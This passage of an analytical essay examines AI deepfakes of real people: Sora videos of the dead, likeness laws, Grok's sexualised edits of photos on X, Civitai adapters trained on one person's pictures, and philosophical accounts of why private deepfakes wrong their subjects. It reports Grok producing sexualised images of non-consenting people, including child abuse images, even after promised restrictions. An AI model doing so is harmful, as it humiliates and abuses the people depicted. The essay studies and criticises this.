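Users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October OpenAI and his estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him at the estate's request. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used. It let representatives of other dead people request the same exclusion. Some videos also showed living people without their consent, despite OpenAI's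 rule. The actor Bryan Cranston was one of them, and OpenAI promised stronger safeguards after he complained to his union. In March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app.

Sora required living people to opt in, but it allowed videos of the dead until someone objected on their behalf. This can be defended on the grounds that the dead cannot consent and that requiring their consent would end historical drama, though some people made their wishes known while they were alive. Robin Williams signed a trust deed that restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death in 2014. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. A consent test can respect an instruction like Williams's, but it cannot be applied to the many people who died without imagining such a product.

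The harm test depends on whether anything can set back the interests of someone who no longer exists. Some philosophers hold that a person's interest in their reputation or life's work can outlast them, while others think that only what a person experiences can make their life go worse. Relatives can suffer, but if their distress were enough to establish a wrong, a distressed family could veto an honest biography.

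Contextual integrity starts from the norms people already follow when they represent the dead, and these norms are fairly permissive. In *Selma*, an actor plays King and delivers speeches that the film-makers wrote, because another studio held the film rights to the real ones. Few viewers would say that the film wronged him. The audience knows it is watching an actor in a drama, and the invented words help to tell what King did.

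People seem to expect those who represent the dead to help others remember, understand or mourn them, and to make clear what is real. *A Privacy Torts Solution to Postmortem Deepfakes*, a 2022 American law review note, describes several cases that test these expectations. MIT researchers made a deepfake of Richard Nixon delivering the speech prepared in case the first moon landing failed. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, made a deepfake of him urging people to vote for gun control. A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice to read an email he had written but never read aloud.

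Viewers of the Nixon video learn about a speech that really existed, and the Oliver video is an act of mourning as well as a political appeal. Bourdain's case is the hardest, because the words were his own. The film's director said that people close to Bourdain had approved, but his former wife denied that she had. Even if everyone had approved, viewers of a documentary would still expect a voice to be a recording unless told otherwise. The director could have told them with a caption.

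The insulting videos of King fail on every count. They did not help anyone remember him, and a realistic clip can circulate outside the app and get mixed in with genuine footage. Their makers lost little when OpenAI stopped them, since they could still mock him in words or drawings. A crude cartoon of King might be just as disrespectful, but nobody would mistake it for a record of something he said.

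### Who can complain for the dead

Even if the videos broke a norm, it remains unclear whom they wronged, and King himself is one candidate. A doctor must keep a patient's secrets after the patient dies, unless the patient waived that duty while alive. Most people would say that a doctor who gossips about a dead patient wrongs the patient and not only the family. If a patient's claim to confidentiality can survive death, a claim against degrading imitation might too. The case is strongest for people like Williams, who left instructions.

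Relatives may also be wronged. Zelda Williams had her own complaint about people who kept sending her the videos, whether or not they had also wronged her father. *A Privacy Torts Solution to Postmortem Deepfakes* explains that American privacy law recognises neither a relative's complaint nor one made on behalf of the dead. Emotional injuries end when the person who could feel them dies, and relatives cannot sue for invasion of the dead person's privacy or damage to his reputation. The note argues for an exception to protect the memory of the dead.

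Rothman describes a third group, "future-decedents", who are living people troubled by what others may do with their likenesses after they die. The worry can harm them now, and they can consent or refuse now. Their interest supports a general rule about the dead, but it does not show that a particular video of King wronged anyone. The public also has a stake in an accurate record of the civil rights movement, much as citizens have a stake in the secrecy of each other's ballots.

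OpenAI responded by dealing with estates, which are easy to identify. But an estate may want different things from the person it represents. In 2018 King's estate licensed part of one of his sermons for a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks, and many people were appalled. In the same sermon King had warned against being taken in by advertisers and spending too much on cars. Although the recording was genuine and the estate had agreed, the advertisement arguably broke the norms of remembrance more clearly than some unauthorised tributes do.

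### Three kinds of likeness law

The right of publicity lets people in the United States sue over unauthorised uses of their name, face or voice. It comes from state law, so it varies across the country. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed broader protection through an amendment to the Danish copyright act. The NO FAKES bill, introduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas.

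| Law or proposal | What it covers | The dead | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California common law | Using someone's identity to one's own advantage, without consent, so that injury results | A separate statute, for people whose identity had commercial value when they died | Consent and harm together |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Using a name, face or voice for advertising or trade without written consent | A separate provision, for performers only | Consent, for commercial uses |
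| Danish draft of 2025 | Publishing a realistic digital imitation of anyone without consent | Protection for 50 years after death | Consent |
| NO FAKES bill, as introduced in April 2025 | Making or distributing a highly realistic digital replica without authorisation | The right continues after death | Consent, which a representative may give |

All four rely mainly on consent, and only the Californian rule also requires an injury. Contextual norms appear mostly in the exceptions, such as those for parody and satire in the Danish draft and for news reporting and documentaries in the American bill.

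Under these laws, liability depends on whether the output resembles someone, not on where the data came from. That helps Johansson more than it helps the book narrators. The NO FAKES bill defines a digital replica as a computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. If enough listeners identified Sky as Johansson, she might have a claim even though OpenAI never used her recordings. The actress whose recordings it did use, however, could say that Sky replicated her own voice. Training that leaves no recognisable trace of a person in the output falls outside the definition. Unlike most states' laws, Tennessee's 2024 law also covers software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness without authorisation.

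Copyright can override state publicity rights. Rothman describes the case of the singer Debra Laws. Sony licensed her recording for use in another song without asking her, and a federal appeals court held that copyright law allowed this and displaced her publicity claim. Actors who let a studio scan them could lose their publicity claims in the same way if the studio owns the copyright in the scan.

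Rothman mainly objects that the NO FAKES bill protects consent in form more than in substance. Licences under the bill can be broad and last for years, and an authorised representative can approve a use without consulting the person it depicts. The bill also does nothing about deceiving the public. New York's law on replicas of dead performers also moved away from addressing deception in December 2025, when the state removed the requirement that a replica be likely to deceive. Rothman would ask both whether the person in any deepfake agreed to it and whether it deceives its audience.

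Her second question concerns a different victim. In 2020 the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari recorded a campaign video in English and released a version in which software made him appear to speak Haryanvi, a language common among the migrant workers he wanted to reach. He agreed to the imitation and gained from it, so he was not wronged under the consent and harm tests. If anyone had a complaint, it was the voters who believed he spoke their language.

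## Sexualised edits of ordinary photographs by Grok

The people whose photographs Grok sexualised on X had no chance to approve or refuse the edits, whereas Manoj Tiwari approved the altered video of himself and gained from it. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded. In December 2024 xAI integrated it into X, Musk's social network, where users can now call on it in public threads. In December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature. Users began replying to other people's photographs with requests to sexualise them, and Grok posted the results in the same thread.

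*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how this differed from earlier abuse. Someone who wanted such an image used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, make the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X, the tool and the photographs were in the same place, and Grok published each image as soon as it made it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people in the weeks after the launch. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", mostly women. That category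 doesn't show whether anyone objected. Daisy Dixon, whom users had repeatedly undressed in images made with Grok, told the BBC that she felt "humiliated", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

### The company's changes and the regulators' response

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical restrictions to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop the undressing of people in images where this is illegal, which left open what X would do elsewhere.

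Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok.

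Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that since October the case has focused on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. At that point Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against the company.

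The European Commission opened its own investigation early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation had not concluded when Vergnolle wrote about it in December. She found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

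In November, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X, accusing them of misleading consumers about safeguards. The operator replied that the people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get round its protections (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). xAI had already sued one user in July on similar grounds (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

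### How often Grok complied after the changes

After X refused to give Fontana and colleagues data for research, they set up ten accounts that visited the public page of Grok's replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image, and could still retrieve the images in 50,041 of these. Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model, examined the text and images and flagged 2,643 conversations. One person then checked all of these and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it.

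These 1,526 cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The researchers couldn't ask the people depicted in the other 1,469 cases whether they had agreed. Some may have, but most probably had not.

Of the people depicted, 80.9% presented as feminine. Qwen3.5 classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. These figures for public role are much less reliable than the one for gender. In a sample, the model matched the human annotators' agreed answer only 52% of the time, often confusing private people with content creators. Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher, but it could be lower if the model more often mistook other people for private individuals.

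The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20.3% of the cases, about 34 each. This concentration fits the company's description of determined abusers, but 669 users had only one confirmed case.

The researchers collected all their data after X's January changes, so they can show that the changes didn't stop the images, but not whether the changes reduced their number. Their estimate also leaves out private use of Grok and deleted conversations. They used a single annotator for the main check to avoid exposing more people to the images, so the count depends on one person's judgement of what is intimate.

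### Which stage the wrong belongs to

Users usually supplied the photograph or pointed Grok to one already on X. Even if xAI had never trained Grok on any picture of a particular woman, a user could have given it her photograph and got much the same result. Her face would come from that photograph, and the rest from what the model had learned about bodies in general. Her complaint is therefore about the output and its circulation, which began immediately on X.

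A girl suing xAI in a class action alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make over 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. She says the images were then shared online, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). If her account is right, her complaint is the same whether or not Grok was trained on any picture of her.

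The user and the company can both wrong the person depicted. The user chooses her and asks for the image, while the company's system makes it and posts it from Grok's own account. LAION could say that it did not know about Lapine's photographs until her friend wrote. xAI has less excuse when the user states in the request that the subject has not consented.

Training matters more for people whose sexual images were in the training data. The same class action also names Stability AI, alleging that it trained an early version of Stable Diffusion on a dataset containing explicit material. Vergnolle mentions similar accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images. Training on a record of a child's abuse would wrong that child whatever the model later produced, because the child has a claim that nobody should use the record to build a product.

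Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the sexual images Grok generates, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If so, a woman whose ordinary photograph Grok sexualised would also have a complaint about training, because xAI would be reusing an image it should never have made.

Developers also decide during training how well a model can produce nudity, and afterwards which requests it will refuse. Careless decisions can wrong the people whose photographs users later supply. But a developer owes these people care because the tool can be used against them, not because it was trained on their data.

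### A holiday photograph in a different context

Suppose a teacher posts a photograph of herself at the beach on her public X account, and a stranger has Grok turn it into a sexual image in a reply. The subject is the same, and the recipients may be too, since her followers can see both pictures. But the sender is now Grok's account, posting at the stranger's request, and the information has changed from a record of a holiday to a sexual depiction. The transmission principle has also changed, because she posted the photograph for people to look at and comment on, not to turn into sexual images.

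The sexual image is false, but contextual integrity can cover some falsehoods. In Holmen's case, the company broke the condition that people should check damaging information before passing it on. Accuracy can't be the main issue for the teacher, because anyone reading the thread can see the stranger's request and knows the picture is fake, so labelling it as AI-generated would not answer her complaint.

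The relevant norm is that a person decides whether others may make sexual images of her and who may see them. This norm of intimate life covers a sexual image made from a holiday photograph at the beach, just as medical norms cover heart disease inferred from step counts.

Fontana and colleagues cite survey evidence for this norm. In a 2024 study by Brigham and others, American participants strongly opposed creating or sharing AI-generated intimate images without consent, especially images of sexual acts. Attitudes varied with gender, the relationship to the image's creator and views on sexual consent. The survey cannot show that the norm is legitimate, but the evaluation supports it. The stranger gains a little amusement or arousal, while the teacher is humiliated in front of people she knows. If women expect this, some will stop posting photographs. Because the practice mostly targets women,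 it also makes it harder for them to take part in public life on equal terms.

The norm also protects a claim that belongs to the teacher, since she could waive that claim by asking for the image herself. Contextual integrity therefore supports the conclusion that the stranger and the company wrong her.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

Under the consent test, the stranger and the company wrong the teacher because she did not agree to the sexualised image. But she would not have agreed to an edit that moved her to a different beach either, and that edit would be trivial by comparison. Contextual integrity attributes the difference to the kind of information in the new picture, though the norm it relies on is itself a rule about consent.

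The harm test explains why sexual images can be so serious. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews that McGlynn and others (2021) conducted with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which includes both real and fabricated images. The victims described distress, isolation and damaged relationships. But distress alone does not establish a wrong, so a defender of the harm test must still explain what claim the sexual image breaches. There is also much less to object to under the test if the teacher and everyone she knows happen not to see the thread, and images that only their maker sees are a harder problem for it.

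The tests also give different results for X's first change, which limited edits to paying subscribers. The limit may reduce the number of images and therefore the harm, but it doesn't give the people depicted any say.

### Why sexual images need their own consent

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, explains why a depicted person in particular can object to the making of a sexual deepfake. The argument has six steps:

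1. Whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether making an image of it is permissible. A witness may testify in a British court, for example, but nobody may photograph her there.
2. Making a sexual image of someone requires her consent, separately from any consent to sex. A couple who have sex in a rented flat have not thereby agreed to a hidden camera.
3. An image can be "of" someone because it resembles her or because it has a material connection to her, as a photograph does. A blurred photograph is still of her even if nobody can recognise her.
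4. Editing a photograph does not necessarily break either link.
5. Adding sexual content to an ordinary photograph can turn it into a sexual image of the person in it.
6. So anyone who makes a sexual deepfake of her without her consent wrongs her.

Benn supports the fourth step by arguing that no sharp line separates photographs from doctored images. Victorian studios routinely slimmed their customers' waists, and a phone filter can alter the image before the user takes the picture, so no unedited original exists. For the fifth step, she uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which material counts as pornography if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to treat it as pornography. The same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could therefore be pornography in one magazine and not in another.

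Accepting a website's terms is not the kind of consent Benn means, and she doubts that anyone can give blanket consent to sexual images in advance. Children cannot consent to sexual images of themselves, and their parents cannot consent for them as they could to an operation, so every such image wrongs the child.

Benn denies that privacy explains the wrong, arguing that if the original photograph was public, the deepfake reveals nothing about the person's private life, so the violation of privacy is "merely simulated". This is a good objection to theories that define privacy as freedom from intrusion, but it is less effective against contextual integrity, which doesn't require an intrusion and can apply norms about sexual information to a fabricated image.

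The fifth step is the most doubtful when applied to Grok. Some users may sexualise a picture of a politician as a joke, and their audience may laugh at it without treating it as pornography. Benn allows that other uses of a person's image, such as advertising, may also require consent, but extending that requirement to mockery would need a separate argument. A norm about sexual depictions covers the joke more easily, though it has to leave some room for satire.

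### Training pictures that leave no trace

One of Benn's two links to a person can exist without the other. She describes identical twins, one of whom makes pornography. The other twin may worry that people will think the pictures show her, even though no camera recorded her. Johansson's complaint about Sky is similar if OpenAI used only the other actress's recordings.

The material link might extend to people whose pictures were in the training data, since each picture slightly adjusted the weights the model uses to make every image. Benn notes that if the link never becomes too weak to count, anyone whose picture helped train a model could object when someone uses that model to make pornography. She does not say when the link becomes too weak, but suggests that it may be when someone takes a single pixel from a photograph to set the skin colour in a sexual image.

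The chain probably breaks for most training pictures. If Grok had edited a different photograph instead of the teacher's, it would have produced a different image. But if her photograph was only one of billions used in training, a sexual image of someone else would look almost the same without it. A causal contribution alone does not make an image "of" someone. A photographer helps to cause every picture she takes, as Benn acknowledges, but we don't usually say the pictures are of her.

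An unbreakable chain from training photographs to generated images would also imply, implausibly, that an adult who used a model to make a sexual image of herself needed permission from everyone in the training set. There might still be reasons to ban such models, but each image does not depict the millions of people whose photographs were used in training. The link is stronger if a model reproduces a memorized picture, or has learned a celebrity's face so well that a user can generate it from her name alone.

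People whose pictures leave no visible trace in the generated images may still object to having contributed to them. Benn imagines someone who posts photographs of tidy playrooms and finds that others have used them as backgrounds for child pornography. That person is not in the images but can reasonably object to contributing to them. Someone may also object that a company trained a model on her holiday photographs and then let people use it for abuse. Her complaint is stronger if the company broke the terms on which she shared the photographs or knew how people would use the model, but this complaint does not make the resulting images "of" her.

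### Whether contextual integrity needs a dignity condition

In *CA-CI*, Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) propose two additions to contextual integrity. The first makes purpose a separate parameter, so that an analyst can see when a company uses the same data for something new. The second makes an information flow permissible only if it secures people's dignity as well as fitting its context.

They define dignity using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that people need for a dignified life. These include bodily health, practical reason, control over one's environment, and affiliation, which covers being treated as a person of equal worth. If a flow pushes people below the minimum on any of the ten, the company must change the flow or add safeguards.

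Their main example is the delivery company Foodinho, which used customers' ratings to evaluate its riders. Rating a delivery is normal in a marketplace, but using the ratings to manage workers also brings in the norms of employment, so the test gives an ambiguous result. The dignity condition helps resolve this. Riders who don't know how the company profiles them, or can't contest its decisions, have less control over their working lives. The company should therefore tell them about the system and let them challenge its results.

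Of Nussbaum's capabilities, affiliation is the most relevant to the teacher, because the stranger treats her as sexual material for other people's use. Bodily integrity also seems relevant, but Nussbaum uses it to cover freedom of movement, safety from assault, and choice in sexuality and reproduction, and it is unclear whether a fabricated image takes any of these away.

Contextual integrity can condemn the image without the new condition, because the edit breaks a norm that the evaluation upholds, and the evaluation can already count dignity as a general moral value. The new condition makes dignity a minimum. Without that minimum, the small pleasures of many viewers might together outweigh one woman's humiliation. A minimum would also protect her if people got used to such images, because it does not depend on what they expect.

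The condition still needs a rule about consent. An adult who asks for a sexual image of herself does not necessarily lose any dignity, even if the picture is identical to one a stranger requests. It is also unclear how insulting an image must be to fall below the minimum. The condition is therefore more useful for stopping companies from treating a clear wrong as outweighed by benefits than for identifying one.

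### The Take It Down Act and the European ban

Lawmakers have relied mainly on consent. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. If a fabricated image shows an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm. The offence therefore tests for both consent and harm in these cases. It covers publishing an image rather than making one. Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

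Under the Act, an intimate image must show nudity or sexually explicit conduct. Fontana and colleagues found that only 42.2% of the confirmed conversations included a request to remove clothing or increase nudity, so many of the images may fall outside the Act. People may also dispute who published an image that a user requested and Grok posted.

The EU has gone further by banning the supply and use of systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban, part of its AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Providers must build in safeguards before putting a system on the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban applies regardless of whose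 pictures trained the system. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*), though that is too soon to judge the ban. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are a better answer than enforcing existing law.

Early evidence on the American law is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues report that Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums used for such images and found that new US regulation had not suppressed activity there. That study appeared in February 2026, too early to measure the effect of the 48-hour rule. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed the month the Act became law, and its users may have moved to other forums.

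Platforms did need a rule about removal. In an earlier test on X, Qiwei and others (2024) reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringement. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright but removed none of the rest within three weeks. The 48-hour rule gives the people depicted a way to demand removal that is comparable to a copyright report. Fontana and colleagues collected their data before the rule took effect, so their figures can't be used to tell whether X complies. Even if X removes an image of the teacher on time, her followers may have had two days to see and copy it.

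## Models trained to depict one person, and images nobody else sees

Grok did not need to be trained on the teacher's pictures to sexualise one of them, but some people train image models solely to depict one person, which requires that person's photographs. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such models on Civitai, a website where people share image models that anyone can download and run on a home computer.

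The count relies on the names, tags and descriptions that uploaders attach to their models. The team collected every model with the tag "Celebrity", after finding that these models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. For ethical reasons, they generated no images. By December 2024, about two years after Civitai opened, the site held 34,439 such models, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded these models, about half had uploaded only one, and one user had uploaded 975.

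Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actresses or musicians, but 14 of the models depicted performers in pornography and 13 depicted internet personalities. Some targets were hardly famous. More than a thousand models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. To check this pattern more widely, the team read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, on Civitai and on the larger model-sharing site Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women.

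The metadata are weaker evidence of how people use the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The rule covered the example images on the site but not what a model could produce afterwards. Hawkins and colleagues found no model description that mentioned the consent of the person depicted. One download may lead to thousands of images or to none, and the figures leave out models traded privately.

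*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar count: 33,804 of 221,304 items on Civitai were designed to replicate real people. Civitai later banned all deepfakes of real people. About 5,000 of the models then reappeared on Hugging Face, and the ban doesn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

### What the extra training does

A general image model has learned what faces have in common, but it usually cannot produce the face of an Instagram user with a small following. To generate images of her, someone trains the model further on photographs of her. The usual method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, which people can share as a separate file. The adapter steers the model towards her face, and the general model supplies bodies, clothes, rooms and lighting. Some people who upload adapters report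 training them on as few as 20 photographs.

The adapter would not exist without her photographs, so they matter far more than the patient's forum post did, and the harm test can count the results of the training as results of using her data. Benn's material link between a person and an image is also strong here.

Publishing an adapter of this woman without asking her is wrong from the start under the consent test. Under the harm test, it is wrong once somebody uses the adapter to humiliate her, and at least a serious risk before then. It also violates contextual integrity, because she showed her followers pictures of her life, and the uploader has given strangers a way to produce her face in any scene they like. That changes the recipients, the type of information and the conditions. She could waive her objection, as people do when they train adapters on their own faces, so the norm protects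 a claim of hers. The tests disagree when nobody publishes anything.

### A video with no audience

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a case in which a deepfake has none of the usual consequences. In a version with the teacher, a man uses pictures she has posted publicly to make a pornographic deepfake of her for himself. She can never find out, and nobody else can ever see the video or learn that it exists. No real computer can guarantee this, but the case lets us ask whether anything is still wrong when there is no risk of exposure.

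Öhman expected most people to say that the man does something wrong. He also noticed that this is hard to square with what people think about sexual fantasies. The following three claims each look plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. It is wrong to make such a video of someone without her consent.
2. It is not normally wrong to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent.
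3. If nobody else can ever know about the video, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Öhman had no data for the first claim. The survey by Brigham and others, *Violation of my body* (2024), only partly supports it. Participants objected to creating such images, though less strongly than to sharing them. But someone who imagines a deepfake of herself to answer a survey is imagining one she knows about. An essay published by BOOM agrees that many people strongly feel that even private use is wrong, and that it is surprisingly hard to say why.

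The teacher suffers no injury under the harm test. She keeps her job and her reputation, and she is not distressed, because she never learns of the video. There is not even a risk of harm, which might have counted when the employer threw the patient's letter away unread. The philosopher Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that the man does not harm her by treating her as a sexual object. On this view, objectifying someone often wrongs her, but it does not make her life go worse if the man never meets her or mentions her to anyone.

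A defender of the harm test can accept that the man does no wrong and try to explain away the intuition that he does. People learned to condemn such videos in a world where files leak and laptops get stolen, and they may still react the same way when a philosopher tells them to assume perfect secrecy. This suspicion is reasonable, but it would equally explain away the complaint of the householder whose kitchen a stranger used for an hour, and most people still think the stranger wronged him after hearing that nothing was damaged or at risk.

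Under the consent test, the video is wrong because the teacher did not agree to it. But she did not agree to the man's fantasies either, so anyone who uses the test has to explain why he needs her permission for the video but not for the fantasies. That requires an account of what is hers to decide.

### Explanations that look to society

Öhman's own solution is to consider the practice instead of the single video. Men make and watch most deepfake pornography, and most of it depicts women. He argues that the practice as a whole helps to degrade women, even though no single video makes a noticeable difference. Sexual fantasies in general do not have this effect. The figures on adapters support his premise about gender. But on this account the teacher has no more of a complaint than any other woman, just as all citizens have the same complaint against a voter who shows her ballot to a party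 agent. Öhman accepts something close to this, since he judges that the man's act by itself is no worse than a fantasy.

Kirkpatrick objects that such a video would also wrong a rich, powerful, heterosexual white man. If so, oppression may explain why deepfakes of women are worse, but it cannot be the only reason they are wrong.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, explain how deepfake pornography wrongs the individual woman it depicts. They observe that people who order it ask for a specific actress, acquaintance or former girlfriend, and want to see her do whatever they choose. Rini and Cohen call this "virtual domination", an extreme way of turning a particular woman into an object. The idea fits adapters well, because uploaders usually name them after the person they depict. It fits the secret video less clearly, because the man gains control over a picture but no power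 over the teacher. If his attitude is enough to wrong her, a man who fantasises about her with the same attitude wrongs her too.

Rini and Cohen also describe "illocutionary harm", which is pressuring someone into saying something she did not want to say. A politician may have to call a press conference to deny that he appears in a sex video, and Rini and Cohen think this harms him even if everyone believes the denial. This kind of harm plainly requires other people, so the teacher does not suffer it, because nobody will ever ask the teacher to deny anything.

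De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues for a right to digital self-representation. Other people recognise us by our faces and voices, and we use both to work out with others who we are. A realistic video of a person doing something she would refuse to do interferes with that process. De Ruiter quotes women who found deepfakes of themselves and wanted to shout that it was not them. She says a deepfake would wrong its target even if only the target saw it, which goes further than an account based on reputation. But in Öhman's case even the target, a teacher, never sees the video, so it is hard to say how it interferes with anything between the teacher and other people.

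De Ruiter also relies on Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Under that principle, the man might be acting wrongly even if nobody else sees his video, but the principle alone does not distinguish the video from a fantasy that uses the teacher in the same way.

The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They argue that people have a right against others tampering with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in shaping their own relationships. Spreading a false sexual video violates that right, and realistic video is especially effective because viewers find it hard to disbelieve what they seem to see. A man who keeps the video to himself does not set out to change how anyone sees the teacher. Story and Jenkins find his conduct worrying, partly because it could affect how he behaves towards her, but they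 doubt that it is inherently wrong. Their position is consistent, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain why his conduct is wrong even if nobody else sees the video.

### Authority over one's image

Kirkpatrick offers such an explanation. He takes from the philosopher David Owens a distinction between interests like health or popularity, which people have whatever their rights, and an interest in having authority, which means being the one who decides what others may do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

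1. Some acts wrong a person without making her any worse off. Someone who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph a friend wrongs the friend, even if nobody ever learns of it.
2. The best explanation is that people have an interest in authority for its own sake. It matters to them that they decide who may enter their house, or whether to release someone from a promise.
3. People have the same kind of interest in their image, and in particular in whether others use their face or voice to generate new performances.
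4. Someone who makes a deepfake without permission takes that decision away from the person depicted.
5. So he wrongs her, whether or not anyone finds out.

The third step is the one that needs defending, and Kirkpatrick supports it with two examples. In one, a body double re-enacts a scene that a pornographic actor performed and agreed to release. A deepfaker then puts the actor's face on the double and distributes the result, a frame-by-frame duplicate of the original. Viewers learn nothing false or previously private about what the actor has done. Kirkpatrick thinks the deepfaker still wrongs the actor.

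In the other example, a man owes a creditor £50 and intends to pay. Before he can, the creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. Although the money was due, the creditor has wronged him by acting in his place. Kirkpatrick adds that the forgery would have been wrong even if the creditor had died before cashing the cheque. He concludes that the deepfaker has likewise "forged" a performance, and that the actor's complaint is about who produced it, not what it shows.

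The cheque analogy gives Kirkpatrick's argument less support than it needs. The creditor stole a chequebook, which is already wrong. He also meant the bank to treat the signature as the debtor's own act, whereas the man with the secret video will never present it to anyone as something the teacher did. He is more like someone who practises a colleague's signature in a notebook and never shows anyone, and it is doubtful that this wrongs the colleague.

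The duplicated scene is better evidence because it rules out both false and newly revealed information as the source of the wrong. But the scene has an audience, and the actor's work suggests another explanation. Performers, like the voice actors in the Lovo case, sell particular recordings on particular terms, and the deepfaker has taken another performance without paying or asking. So neither example establishes that someone is wronged when there is no audience.

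For that, Kirkpatrick has to rely mainly on intuition about Öhman's case. He admits that some readers will see the private video as a fantasy with technical help, and he calls the disagreement an "intuition stalemate". He notes that people broadly agree that raping an unconscious person is a grave wrong even if the victim never finds out, but that they don't broadly agree about private deepfakes. He therefore presents his view as an explanation of why the man does wrong, for readers who already think that he does.

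### Simulation, drawing and fantasy

Kirkpatrick limits people's authority over their image to what he calls simulation, because authority over every use would mean needing a stranger's permission to show a hairdresser a photograph of her haircut. A painter or cartoonist interprets the person they depict through their own skill, and the result is a comment about her. Deepfake software processes recordings of her face as raw material and produces what looks like a performance by her. He thinks a label or watermark does not help, because viewers learn that the performance is fake but she still doesn't get to decide whether to be simulated.

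Kirkpatrick rejects Öhman's third claim because he separates simulation from fantasy in a different way. A man who fantasises while looking at a yearbook photograph has only used it to prompt a thought, and other people have no authority over his thoughts. But a deepfake is a lasting object outside his mind, so shared rules can apply to making it.

A diary that describes the fantasy in detail is also a lasting object, yet few people would say that the diarist wrongs the person he writes about. So the lasting object cannot be the whole difference, and the distinction between simulation and depiction has to account for most of it. The table applies that distinction to four things a person might do in complete secrecy.

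| Secret act | Kind of act | Verdict if simulation is the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasising about a person in a yearbook photograph | Thought | No wrong |
| Painting a realistic pornographic picture of her by hand | Depiction | No wrong |
| Generating a pornographic video of her | Simulation | Wrong |
| Generating a video of her juggling | Simulation | Wrong |

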